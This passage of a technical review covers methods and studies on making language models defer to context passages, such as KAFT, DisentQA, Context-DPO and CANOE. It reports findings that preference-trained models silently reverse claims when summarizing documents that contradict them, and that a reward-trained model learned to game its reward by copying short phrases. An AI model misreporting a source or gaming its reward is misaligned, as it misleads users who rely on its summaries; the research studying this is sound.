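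The largest T5 model generated the false answers for the counterfactual passages. Its prompt began "Let's play a game of writing fake answers" and gave examples, such as replacing Germany with Somalia as the country the United States fought in the First World War. The software discarded suggestions that were too long or too similar to the true answer, then replaced every mention of the true answer in the passage with the false one. This method aims for plausible substitutes, whereas Longpre and colleagues had picked theirs at random from answers of the same type. QASC has no counterfactual passages. Going by the sampling weights, only about one training example in twenty was counterfactual.

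### One question with four contexts

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. According to the original passage, ministers declared it disbanded on 25 February 1991 at a meeting in Hungary. T5's false answer was Russia. The table shows how the question would look with each kind of context. Its irrelevant passages are illustrative.

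| Context | What the passage says | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The ministers met in Hungary | Hungary (from context) |
| Counterfactual | The ministers met in Russia | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | How Norman art survived (easy), or how the Pact began in 1955 (hard) | The closed-book answer (irrelevant context) |
| Empty | Nothing | The closed-book answer (empty context) |

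If the original model answers "Poland" without a passage, "Poland" is the target in the last two rows. If it abstains, the target is "unsure".

Each row discourages a shortcut that the other rows allow. A model that has memorized "Hungary" can answer correctly on the relevant passage without reading it, but the same answer is wrong for the counterfactual passage. A model trained on only those two rows could learn to pick out a country from any text, which the irrelevant passages discourage. The empty row maintains the model's ability to answer without a passage.

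A passage counts as relevant here even if the answer it entails is false. The model learns to attach the same "(from context)" tag to Russia as to Hungary, so a user can learn from the tag where the answer came from but not whether to believe it. A model that had learned KAFT's rule perfectly would be faithful to context even when the context is false, and would say that London is the capital of France after reading the London passage. For future work, Li and colleagues sketch a longer priority order in which some sources rank above parametric knowledge and less trustworthy ones rank below it, though someone would still have to decide where each source belongs.

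### What the two measures capture

Li and colleagues measure controllability, roughly the same as deference, with counterfactual passages from TriviaQA. They use only questions that all five original models answered correctly without a passage, so the false passage always contradicts something the model could recall. An answer counts as a success if it contains more than 80% of the words in the passage's answer, not counting common words such as "the".

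Unlike the memorization ratio, this score counts a nonsensical answer as a failure, but it doesn't show whether a failed answer came from memory or was invented.

Robustness is how often the model avoids taking an answer from an irrelevant passage. The test uses SQuAD 2.0 questions that people marked as unanswerable from the accompanying passage. The model succeeds if fewer than half the words in its answer, not counting common words, appear in the passage.

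That test is looser than the training target because it doesn't compare the answer with the model's closed-book answer. A model could score perfectly by replying "unsure" to everything. In the earlier example about British art in Normandy, where other models repeated the passage's "stonework or metalwork", the KAFT model replied "In museums" and tagged the passage as irrelevant. It didn't copy the passage, but its answer isn't very informative.

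### What KAFT achieved

Li and colleagues mainly compare their method with what they call noisy fine-tuning, which uses the same sources but no counterfactual passages. Its target is always the true answer, whether or not the passage supports it. Developers build most question-answering datasets this way.

On the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, KAFT gave 24 times the controllability of noisy fine-tuning and performed about as well on ordinary passages. Its robustness was 6 times that of noisy fine-tuning and 1.6 times that of the original model.

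The first multiple is large in large part because the baseline was weak. KAFT can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so a model with one twenty-fourth of its score followed at most about 4% of the counterfactual passages. The robustness figures imply that noisy fine-tuning had cut the original model's score to roughly a quarter. KAFT avoided that damage and was the only fine-tuning method in the comparison that consistently made models more controllable than they had been before fine-tuning.

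Li and colleagues also found that larger models ignored counterfactual passages more often, both before fine-tuning and after standard kinds of fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same trend in T5 models fine-tuned on Natural Questions. On familiar questions, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger OpenAI models generally deferred more when each model was tested only on facts it knew.

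Li and colleagues trained the largest T5 model on different data mixtures to find out which parts mattered. Using fewer counterfactual passages sharply reduced controllability, and using fewer irrelevant ones sharply reduced robustness. The two effects were fairly separate, although adding counterfactual passages lowered robustness slightly. Training on relevant passages alone produced better controllability than noisy fine-tuning but the worst robustness of all, because the data included no passages that the model should ignore.

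A larger amount of ordinary training data didn't work as well as this mixture. UnifiedQA v2, a model of similar size fine-tuned on 20 question-answering datasets, did worse than the KAFT version of T5 on both measures.

### Did the models learn the false facts?

A model trained on thousands of false answers might memorize them and answer "Russia" even without a passage. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the TriviaQA training questions without passages and counting how often the model gave the planted answer. For the largest PaLM model, the share rose from 0.6% before KAFT to 0.7% after. The biggest rise, from 6.1% to 7.2%, was in the smaller of the two T5 models. The shares were above zero before KAFT because some planted answers were plausible mistakes. T5's may have been higher because a T5 model had written the false answers.

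Training on false answers seems to do more harm when no passage supports them. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA-7B got 10.75% of test questions exactly right after fine-tuning on question-answer pairs with scrambled answers, compared with 28.75% after ordinary fine-tuning. A KAFT model can produce a false training answer by reading the passage, so it has less need to store the falsehood. It is also trained on its own closed-book answers in the examples with no passage.

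However, the two experiments measure slightly different things. The KAFT check detects only the planted answers. If a model had forgotten that the meeting was in Hungary and now answered "Austria", the check would miss the error.

### Noisy labels can matter as much as false passages

Li and colleagues also measured how much a model gains when its training labels match its passages. The next table gives controllability scores on TriviaQA conflicts for models trained without counterfactual passages.

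| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals, simple TriviaQA filter | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals, full TriviaQA filters | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT without counterfactuals or TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The simple filter accepted any document that contained the answer string. Adding the stricter filters raised PaLM's score by 13 points, and dropping TriviaQA altogether raised it by another 19. The models never trained on TriviaQA were the best at following false TriviaQA passages.

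Li and colleagues attribute this to noisy training examples, in which the target answer doesn't follow from the passage. Some of these remained in TriviaQA even after the full filters were applied. Each one trains the model to give an answer that it didn't find in the text. This matches Longpre and colleagues' earlier result with lower-ranked search passages.

Noise may not fully explain the last step. Longpre and colleagues found that remembered answers were most common on questions close to the training data, so dropping TriviaQA from training may also have helped by making its answers less familiar to the model. The comparison between the two filters is cleaner because both models trained on TriviaQA, and in that comparison T5 gained only 3 points.

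A later replication also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can achieve much of KAFT's effect. *ParamMute* (Huang et al.) applied KAFT and standard supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On false passages about a single fact, the untuned model gave the passage's answer 26.2% of the time. Standard fine-tuning raised this to 78.0%, and KAFT to 82.0%. When the passage was true and the model had been wrong, the averages over six datasets were 63.4% for the untuned model, 67.8% for standard fine-tuning and 69.2% for KAFT.

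KAFT therefore led standard fine-tuning by 1 to 5 points in this experiment, depending on the test, a much smaller advantage than the factor of 24 against a noisy baseline. The memorization ratios were almost the same for both methods. But every passage in these tests contained an answer, so the comparison doesn't measure the robustness to irrelevant passages that KAFT's other target is meant to provide.

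### DisentQA: one answer from each source

At about the same time as KAFT, *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) used similar training data to teach T5 to give two answers at once, a contextual answer from the passage and a parametric answer from its own knowledge. If the passage is empty or irrelevant, the contextual answer should be "unanswerable". A user can then see when the two sources disagree, whereas KAFT's priority order resolves the disagreement without showing it to the user.

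One test passage replaces Neil Armstrong with the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon. When asked who took the first steps there, the model gave Highmore as its contextual answer and Armstrong as its parametric answer.

The researchers built their training set from Natural Questions. It has 85,540 ordinary examples, 30,653 counterfactual ones made by Longpre and colleagues' method, and 85,540 each with an empty passage and with a random one. They also trained models that give only the contextual answer, which makes it possible to see what each ingredient adds. These are the results for the 11-billion-parameter T5:

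| Training examples | Correct, true passage | Correct, counterfactual passage | "Unanswerable", random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 79.3% | 66.8% | not tested |
| Plus counterfactual | 80.7% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Plus empty and random | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| Plus all three | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |

Surprisingly, a model trained on tens of thousands of random passages with the answer "unanswerable" gave that answer for only 27.7% of new random passages (right-hand column). Adding counterfactual passages, which all have answers, to the training data raised this to 99.3%.

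A manual analysis of the two-answer version suggests a reason. When the model trained without counterfactual examples failed on a random passage, it always gave the same contextual and parametric answers, and in most cases that answer didn't come from the passage. In its training examples, the two answers matched whenever the passage contained one, so the model didn't have to learn to separate the passage's content from its parametric knowledge. Counterfactual examples require that separation, which seems to help the model detect when a passage has no answer.

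Asking for two answers didn't by itself make the model more faithful to the passage. With the full training set, the two-answer version got 84.9% of the counterfactual questions right, almost the same as the single-answer version.

Its parametric answers also didn't seem to come only from what the model knew before fine-tuning. Neeman and colleagues used the dataset's correct answer as the target for every question, whereas Li and colleagues used the original model's own closed-book answer. Without a passage, the two-answer model was right 31.1% of the time, but only 7.4% on questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the training set, so it may have learned many of its correct answers during fine-tuning. With a counterfactual passage in the prompt, parametric accuracy rose to 44.7%, even though the passage no longer contained the true answer. Neeman and colleagues suspect that the model used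 hints in the rest of the text.

They acknowledge several limits of their data. Substitution works only when the answer is a named entity, so it can't produce a conflict over a yes-or-no question. The passages came from human annotators instead of a search system. The random passages were easy to reject because they had nothing to do with the questions. The edited text may also look unnatural enough to reveal the answer, which would explain why the fully trained model did better on false passages than on true ones.

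### Later datasets and their flaws

More recent datasets address some of these weaknesses. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces PFaithBench, which pairs each question with one passage that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't. In its counterfactual part, the insufficient passage is a copy of the sufficient one with only the key information removed or made vague. Such a passage resembles the near misses that a search engine returns much more closely than a random passage does.

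In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) try to improve the quality of the false passages. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to choose a false answer of the same type as the true one and rewrite the passage to fit it, including any wording that depends on the old answer. They keep an example for training only if a larger "teacher" model gives the new answer when it reads the edited passage, and if the passage makes that answer more predictable.

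Kehelella and Dutta mainly want to transfer a large model's skills to a small one efficiently, rather than to raise deference. With 32 pairs of true and false passages, their method scored an average of 8.8 exact-match points higher on TriviaQA than training on true passages alone. Their check, which removes edited passages that a capable model doesn't follow, would still be useful in a dataset like KAFT's.

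The largest of these newer datasets was built less carefully. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, offer 99,094 counterfactual examples for training models to follow retrieved text. Their software started with 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and looked in each passage for a named entity that matched the answer. It then replaced that entity with another of the same type and similar length, drawn from a bank of 76,953 entities. Of the questions it discarded, 64% had answers that didn't match a named entity in the passage.

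The method is close to what Longpre and colleagues did five years earlier. Some of the resulting passages are odd. After the software replaced Chicago with Amritsar, one passage said the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentioned the "Amritsar White Sox". The software also doesn't update pronouns or shortened names, so a passage may still say "he" after a woman's name replaces a man's.

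Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples in an audit passed every check. The checks were mechanical, such as whether the new name was present and the old one gone, and two of them repeated conditions the software had already enforced. The sample came only from the SQuAD half. One of the three examples printed in the paper, from the TriviaQA half, gives Sri Lanka as the new answer to a question about the currency of the Maldives. The excerpt from its edited passage still says Maldives, which may be an error in the paper rather than in the data. According to the acknowledgements, an AI agent carried out the whole research process and drafted the manuscript, while people supervised, checked facts and revised.

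Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on Faithfulness-QA, so its effect on deference is unknown. The dataset contains no irrelevant passages and lacks the entailment filter that Li and colleagues found necessary for TriviaQA. The likely harm differs from the one Li and colleagues measured. In their noisy examples, the model could get the true answer only from memory, which taught it to ignore the passage. In Faithfulness-QA, the false answer appears only in the passage, so an example whose passage doesn't support that answer would teach the model to extract a name of the right type even if the passage doesn't answer the question. This would probably raise controllability and lower robustness.

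## Why does ordinary fine-tuning often weaken deference to context?

The training sets in the last section were meant to change how models treat passages, but most fine-tuning has another purpose. Instruction fine-tuning, a standard step in building a chat assistant, trains a model on requests paired with good responses. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that this training makes models more deferential to context only at first, even though many of the requests come with a text to work from, such as a table to rank or an article to summarize.

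They fine-tuned three openly available models (Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on the public instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and tested deference every 50 training steps. One test had 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake that makes the Afghan government move its capital from Kabul to Herat. Another used altered biographies of 500 real people, including one in which Enrico Fermi painted the Mona Lisa. A third asked the model to depart from a familiar response, for example by ending the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". The score was the share of outputs that contained the answer the context called for.

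When Llama-2 was trained on TULU, its score on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Its overall score on the conflict tests rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Meanwhile, its average on four standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning kept rising, so a developer who watched only those benchmarks would have missed the decline.

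Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion and found it across the model families and datasets they tried. Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the fall. The fall also doesn't look like ordinary overfitting, because the score on the sayings peaked well before the model finished its first pass through the training data.

### Answers the model already knows

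To find the cause, the researchers changed the training data and fine-tuned Llama-2 again. They first suspected that the model was memorizing facts that the test passages later contradicted. To check this, they removed the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of Alpaca. When they tested the model on passages with false capitals, including one that makes Lyon the capital of France, its deference to context still rose and fell during fine-tuning.

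Training only on the Alpaca examples that come with a context, about 30% of the dataset, gave the same pattern. So did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. A shortage of examples with a context therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and the noisy labels that weakened deference in the KAFT experiments can't explain the fall on SQuAD.

The main factor was whether the model needed the passage to answer the question. If a training passage states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks which instrument she played, the model needs the passage to answer. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model may be able to answer without it. Goyal and colleagues call the first kind of example context-critical and the second non-context-critical.

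They separated the two by removing the context and measuring the probability the model then assigned to the correct response. When they dropped the 25% of Alpaca examples with the most probable responses, deference barely fell during training. With the same filter on SQuAD, it didn't fall at all. However, training on the filtered Alpaca set produced lower benchmark scores than training on the full set.

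Some training examples require the context only for the first few words of the answer. If the task is to list the top five goalscorers from a given country, the first name reveals the country, and the model can fill in the rest from memory. During training, the model sees the correct earlier words as it predicts each new one, so it can learn to predict the later names without using the context.

### Why the fall comes after a rise

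Training changes a model's weights along the negative gradient, the direction that most reduces its error, so examples with large errors have the most influence. At first, the model does badly on questions like the one about Emmy, where memory doesn't help, and it improves by paying more attention to the passage. Once it reads the passage reliably, those errors become small. Much of the remaining error comes from questions like the one about Einstein, where using memory makes the correct answer even more probable. Training then shifts the model back towards memory. The training data doesn't penalize this shift, because the passage and the model's knowledge agree on those questions. The shift leads to wrong answers only when a passage contradicts what the model knows.

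Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a very small network with one layer. Its input has three parts: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The network uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. Under their assumptions, each example pushes attention towards the context by an amount proportional to

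a_c × a_s × (v_c − v_s) × (1 − p)

Here a_c and a_s are the current attention to the context and the subject, v_c and v_s are how strongly each points to the correct answer, and p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. Emmy's name alone suggests no instrument, so v_c is larger than v_s and training pushes attention towards the context. Einstein's name is a stronger clue than the context, so training pushes the network towards memory. As the network learns to rely on the context for Emmy, both a_s and 1 − p shrink, so her example produces a weaker push.

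The proof covers only the first two training steps, at a suitably chosen learning rate, and requires at least as many context-critical examples as non-context-critical ones. In Llama-2 itself, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in deference. The filtering experiments are better evidence for the explanation, because changing the training data largely eliminated the fall in deference.

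In the small network, the problem can also grow during training. As the network trains on Emmy's example, it starts to memorize her instrument, so the example gradually stops being context-critical. Examples that require a remembered fact and supply no context push attention further towards the subject.

### How far the remedies helped

Filtering isn't always practical, because many instruction datasets don't separate the request from its context. An alternative is to train on counterfactual passages. Relying on memory increases the model's error on these passages, so training on them should counteract the drift away from context.

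Goyal and colleagues tested this with passages made by Longpre and colleagues' substitution method. Adding a set of these passages one-tenth the size of Alpaca clearly improved deference on the rewritten biographies, which resemble the added passages, but not on the sayings. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions from 76% to 62%. In TULU, where the added passages made up only 1% of the data, deference improved very little and still declined during training, while SQuAD accuracy hardly changed.

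The researchers say performance on SQuAD fell because the counterfactual examples discouraged answers that agree with known facts. If so, the model had partly learned to avoid familiar answers. Learning only to read the passage would not have hurt performance on SQuAD, where the passages are correct. This is a reason to include true passages whose answers the model doesn't know, since they require it to read the passage without teaching it that familiar answers are wrong.

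They also tried updating only the parts of the network that set attention, not the parts more involved in storing facts. This improved deference on the invented events but not on the biographies or sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) explains the problem the same way and adds counterfactual examples to its training data for retrieval-augmented generation.

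### The chat template and a marker for context

Instruction fine-tuning also teaches a model the chat template, a set of markers showing which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that these markers can make a model worse at using the text it is given.

Researchers hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked eight openly available models to retrieve it. Most models did worse after instruction fine-tuning. Removing the chat template reduced the errors, in some cases to fewer than before fine-tuning. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the hidden sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The fine-tuned model could still find the sentence, but the template made it less likely to do so.

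With the template, the models attended less to the user's text and more to the assistant's. Wang and colleagues trace this bias to training examples in which the response hardly depends on what the user supplied, which is close to Goyal and colleagues' explanation. The test doesn't measure deference directly, because the hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. A model could find the sentence every time and still reject a passage in which London is the capital of France.

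One proposed remedy keeps all the training data but marks the examples that depend on the context. A small model that has already been instruction fine-tuned is run on each example, and software measures the model's attention to the user's text while it processes the response. If the average is above 0.6, the software adds a special indicator to the end of the user's request. Only 10% to 23% of the requests in three common instruction datasets passed this threshold.

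Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of the three datasets, with and without the indicator. The indicator raised accuracy on SQuAD in all nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama-2-7B trained on the ShareGPT dataset gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, rising from 34% to 70%, but its average rating on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. MT-Bench ratings rose in six of the nine comparisons and fell in three.

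Wang and colleagues suggest that users could add the indicator when they want an answer to rely more on the text they provide. Their main experiments don't establish that this works, because they added the indicator to every test question for the models trained with it and compared those models with others that had never seen it. A proper test would switch the indicator on and off in the same model, preferably with passages that contradict the model's parametric knowledge. The model may also associate the indicator with other traits of the marked examples, such as their style, and the researchers warn that this is more likely when few examples are marked.

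### Training with and without passages

If examples that don't need the context weaken deference, adding passages to the training data might strengthen it. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026, *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*) fine-tuned three base models on data derived from the same 29,000 examples, once with supporting passages and once without. They then gave both versions of each model passages at test time. The table shows average scores over 11 datasets, and accuracy on one of them, whose passages conflict with what models learned in training.

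| Base model | Average: trained without → with passages | Conflict questions: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7% → 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2% → 71.0% |

The gains on conflict questions were 12 to 21 points, much larger than the average gains. A few scores fell, including Llama 2's score on a dataset of simple facts, which dropped from 69.8% to 60.2%.

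These results are compatible with the fall in deference that Goyal and colleagues saw when they trained on SQuAD passages. Lee and colleagues compare two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues follow one model through training. A model trained with passages could end up more deferential than one trained without them, but less deferential than it was earlier in training.

The models trained with passages, however, gave weaker answers when tested without them. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained more models on false facts. Models that saw the false answers without passages memorized them more strongly and forgot more of their original knowledge than models that saw the same answers with supporting passages. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that KAFT models rarely memorized the planted answers, but it also suggests that a model trained with passages stores fewer useful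 new facts.

Lee and colleagues also varied the proportion of training examples with passages while keeping the total fixed. A half-and-half mixture gave the best balance between using passages and answering without them. Two separate models, one for questions with a passage and one for questions without, did slightly better, at 56.7 compared with 55.6 for a single mixed model. The choice of model depends only on whether there is a passage, so the London example would go to the more deferential one. Lee and colleagues say they assume the context is reliable and relevant.

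### When later training teaches a model to change its source

After instruction fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further on people's or other models' preferences, partly to make it safe. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this training affects summaries, which should report what a document claims even when the claim is false.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair share a template that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what the models have learned and the other opposes it. Another language model judges whether each one-sentence summary reports the claim unchanged. A summary that does so and adds a clearly separate disclaimer also counts as faithful. The measure is

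FaithGap = faithful summaries of confirming documents (%) − faithful summaries of opposing documents (%)

A gap of zero means the model reports claims equally well whether or not they agree with what it has learned. When given a plain request for a summary, all the models had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 points to 32.3 points (for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). The gap was close to zero on political, moral and other subjects where the models had no confident belief.

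For some openly available models, the researchers could test the versions saved after each stage of training. The gap was small after instruction fine-tuning and grew most during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. In the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 models, DPO raised the gap from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 4.2 to 31.2 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the gap rose from 5.0 to 11.3. A final stage of reinforcement learning did little to reverse this, leaving the gap at 23.2 points in the smaller Tulu model and 31.4 in the larger one.

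The errors also became harder to notice. On safety-related documents that opposed its beliefs, the larger Tulu model reversed the claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. The documents' confident, official tone may have contributed to this. When Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the plain summaries were unfaithful, but the models mostly softened the claims and almost never silently reversed them.

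To see how much of the gap came from safety examples, the researchers repeated Tulu 3's training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without those examples. After DPO, the gap on safety-related documents shrank by 7.5 points, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2. Safety examples therefore explain part of the gap on safety-related documents but little of the overall gap. Removing them also lowered the model's safety score from 80.1 to 48.4.

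Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference pairs mark faithful summaries of opposing documents as the worse response. In their own check, however, a model trained on Tulu 3's preference data to score responses favoured the faithful summary in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% of safety-related pairs. The preference data seems to favour faithful summaries less strongly on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't generally reward changing the source.

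When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary of an opposing document was the preferred response, and reran only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. DPO, which had widened the gap, could also narrow it once the data included cases where the model had to report a claim it would otherwise reject.

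## What do preference optimization and reinforcement learning add?

In Zahraei and colleagues' study, preference training had the side effect of changing how models treat documents. Other researchers have used the same kind of training to raise deference on purpose.

KAFT and similar methods train the model to imitate target answers. They show the model the London passage with the target answer "London" and make that answer more probable, but the example doesn't mark "Paris" as the answer to avoid. Preference optimization supplies both answers and trains the model to favour "London" over "Paris". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

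### Context-DPO and its benchmark

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to be faithful to context. They built a benchmark, ConFiQA, that supplies both the test questions and the training pairs.

They chose popular Wikipedia subjects so that models would probably know the facts, and collected 30,295 facts about them from the Wikidata database. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words around each fact they used. Software then used entity substitution to replace the key name, including its aliases and other forms, with a different one. In one passage, Kyiv is still the capital of Ukraine but lies in South America.

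In the ParamMute paper, Huang and colleagues tested the opinion-based prompt on three sets of false passages from ConFiQA. Each set has 6,000 questions. Questions in the first set require a single fact, while those in the other two require a chain of two to four facts. One fact in the chain is false in the second set, and all are false in the third.

A training pair consists of two responses to the same false passage. The "faithful" response follows the edited facts and the "stubborn" one follows the real facts. One pair concerns *Gully Boy*, an Indian film:

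| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Real facts | The film comes from India, whose currency is the rupee |
| Edited facts | The film comes from the United States, whose currency is the dollar |
| Question | What is the currency of the film's country of origin? |
| Faithful response (preferred) | The film originated in the United States. The currency there is the US dollar. |
| Stubborn response (rejected) | The film originated in India. The currency there is the Indian rupee. |

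Software generates both responses from the same sentence templates, so they differ in facts but not in style, and the model can't learn to prefer one for being longer or more polite.

### The DPO loss

Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

- x is the input, here the false passage followed by the question.
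- y_w is the preferred response (dollar) and y_l the rejected one (rupee).
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
- β controls how far the model may drift from that copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs.

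Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. At the start of training, both fractions are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the dollar response and halves that of the rupee response, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it also falls if both responses become less likely, as long as the drop is larger for the rupee response. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the passage's answer more often, and only tests can show whether it does.

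### What the 35% to 280% improvements mean

Bi and colleagues report improvements of 35% to 280% in the share of replies that give the passage's answer without rejecting it or mentioning the original answer. This measure is strict, so a reply that says Kyiv is in South America according to the passage, but really in Europe, counts as a failure. The table shows this share before and after training, with the relative gain averaged over the three sets.

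| Model | Single fact | Chain, one false fact | Chain, all facts false | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 45.4% → 54.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 30.6% → 54.6% | 21.7% → 48.9% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 21.7% → 48.7% | 14.1% → 46.7% | 152% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 61.2% | 10.0% → 54.9% | 280% |

The percentage gains depend heavily on the starting scores. Qwen2 gained 280% because it started so low, and it still finished with a slightly lower average (63%) than Llama-2 (66%), which gained 35%. For Llama-3, the paper reports a gain of 78%, but its scores give a gain of 99%.

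Without any training, the combined opinion and instruction prompt brought Llama-2 within about 2 points of Context-DPO on both sets of chained facts, but on Qwen2 it trailed Context-DPO by 16 to 24 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone changed scores by at most about 2 points. Bi and colleagues conclude from this that imitation doesn't teach context faithfulness, but later papers, discussed below, found otherwise.

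The effect carried over to two other datasets. On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, the four models gave the passage's answer 51% to 61% of the time before training and 89% to 98% after. Each MQuAKE prompt contains a false statement, such as "Nissan is located in China", and a question that depends on it. With five demonstrations, accuracy on MQuAKE was 58% to 75% before training and 80% to 83% after.

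Bi and colleagues checked for damage with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. No score moved by more than about 2 points, which shows that the models hadn't lost what they knew. But the test supplies no passage, so it can't show whether they would now abandon that knowledge when a document contradicted it.

### CANOE: rewards that software can check

Si, Zhao and colleagues use reinforcement learning in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. Their method, CANOE, needs questions whose answers software can check, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write passages and questions based on about 30,000 Wikidata facts. Each answer is a name from the underlying fact. The resulting 10,000 training examples are of four kinds: passages that state the answer outright, passages that require a chain of facts, mixtures of up to three passages in random order,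 and counterfactual passages.

The training algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the responses score the same, the model learns nothing from them. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

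Rewarding only correct short answers caused a problem. The model learned to copy a few words from the passage whatever the task, and when asked to summarize an article about comedy venues it replied "Comedy clubs." Si and colleagues therefore have the model write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer. Each response can earn three points:

- An accuracy point if the short answer exactly matches the expected one.
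- A proxy point if the model can still find the expected answer when the long answer replaces the passage.
- A format point if the response has the required parts in the required layout.

Suppose the question is where Super Mario comes from. "Super Mario originated from Japan" earns the proxy point because a reader who sees only that sentence can answer "Japan". The proxy is clever but incomplete. A long answer that added an invented release date would also earn the point, because a reader could still easily find "Japan" in it.

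Si and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B. For summarization, the score is the share of summaries with no unsupported statements.

| Test | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false passages | 58.2% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 80.9% |
| ConFiQA, true passages | 59.3% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 84.9% |
| Multiple choice, false passages (FaithEval) | 52.0% | 43.0% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
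| Retrieved passages, four datasets | 44.8% | 21.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| News summaries | 64.2% | 62.2% | 65.2% | 74.4% |
| Average over 11 tasks | 57.4% | 56.4% | 59.8% | 73.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning improved results on the ConFiQA conflicts but didn't raise the average, and it more than halved accuracy on retrieved passages. Reinforcement learning improved results on every test. Some of its advantage may come from reasoning before answering, which training on short target answers doesn't teach.

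The method also outscored GPT-4o, which averaged 65.3%, but that lead depends on the choice of tests. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer on only 42.7% of ConFiQA's false passages. GPT-4o beat the CANOE version of Llama on the retrieved passages (57.8%) and on all three long-answer tasks, including summaries (80.7%). Readers who think a model should resist false passages could count the ConFiQA result in GPT-4o's favour.

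Si and colleagues also asked the FaithEval questions without passages and found that CANOE models kept their factual accuracy. Like the Context-DPO evaluation, this tests whether the models retain the knowledge, but not whether they rely on it when a passage is false.

### Four other ways to favour the passage

*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) has Llama-3-8B write its own training data from SQuAD passages. For each correct answer, the model writes a paraphrase and three bad answers. One adds outside information, one contradicts the passage, and one doesn't address the question. If the passage dates the first civilian Humvee to 1992, the contradictory answer might say 1989.

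The method optimizes the model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers that the network computes after reading the passage, question and answer together. Its contrastive loss is

L = −log[ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

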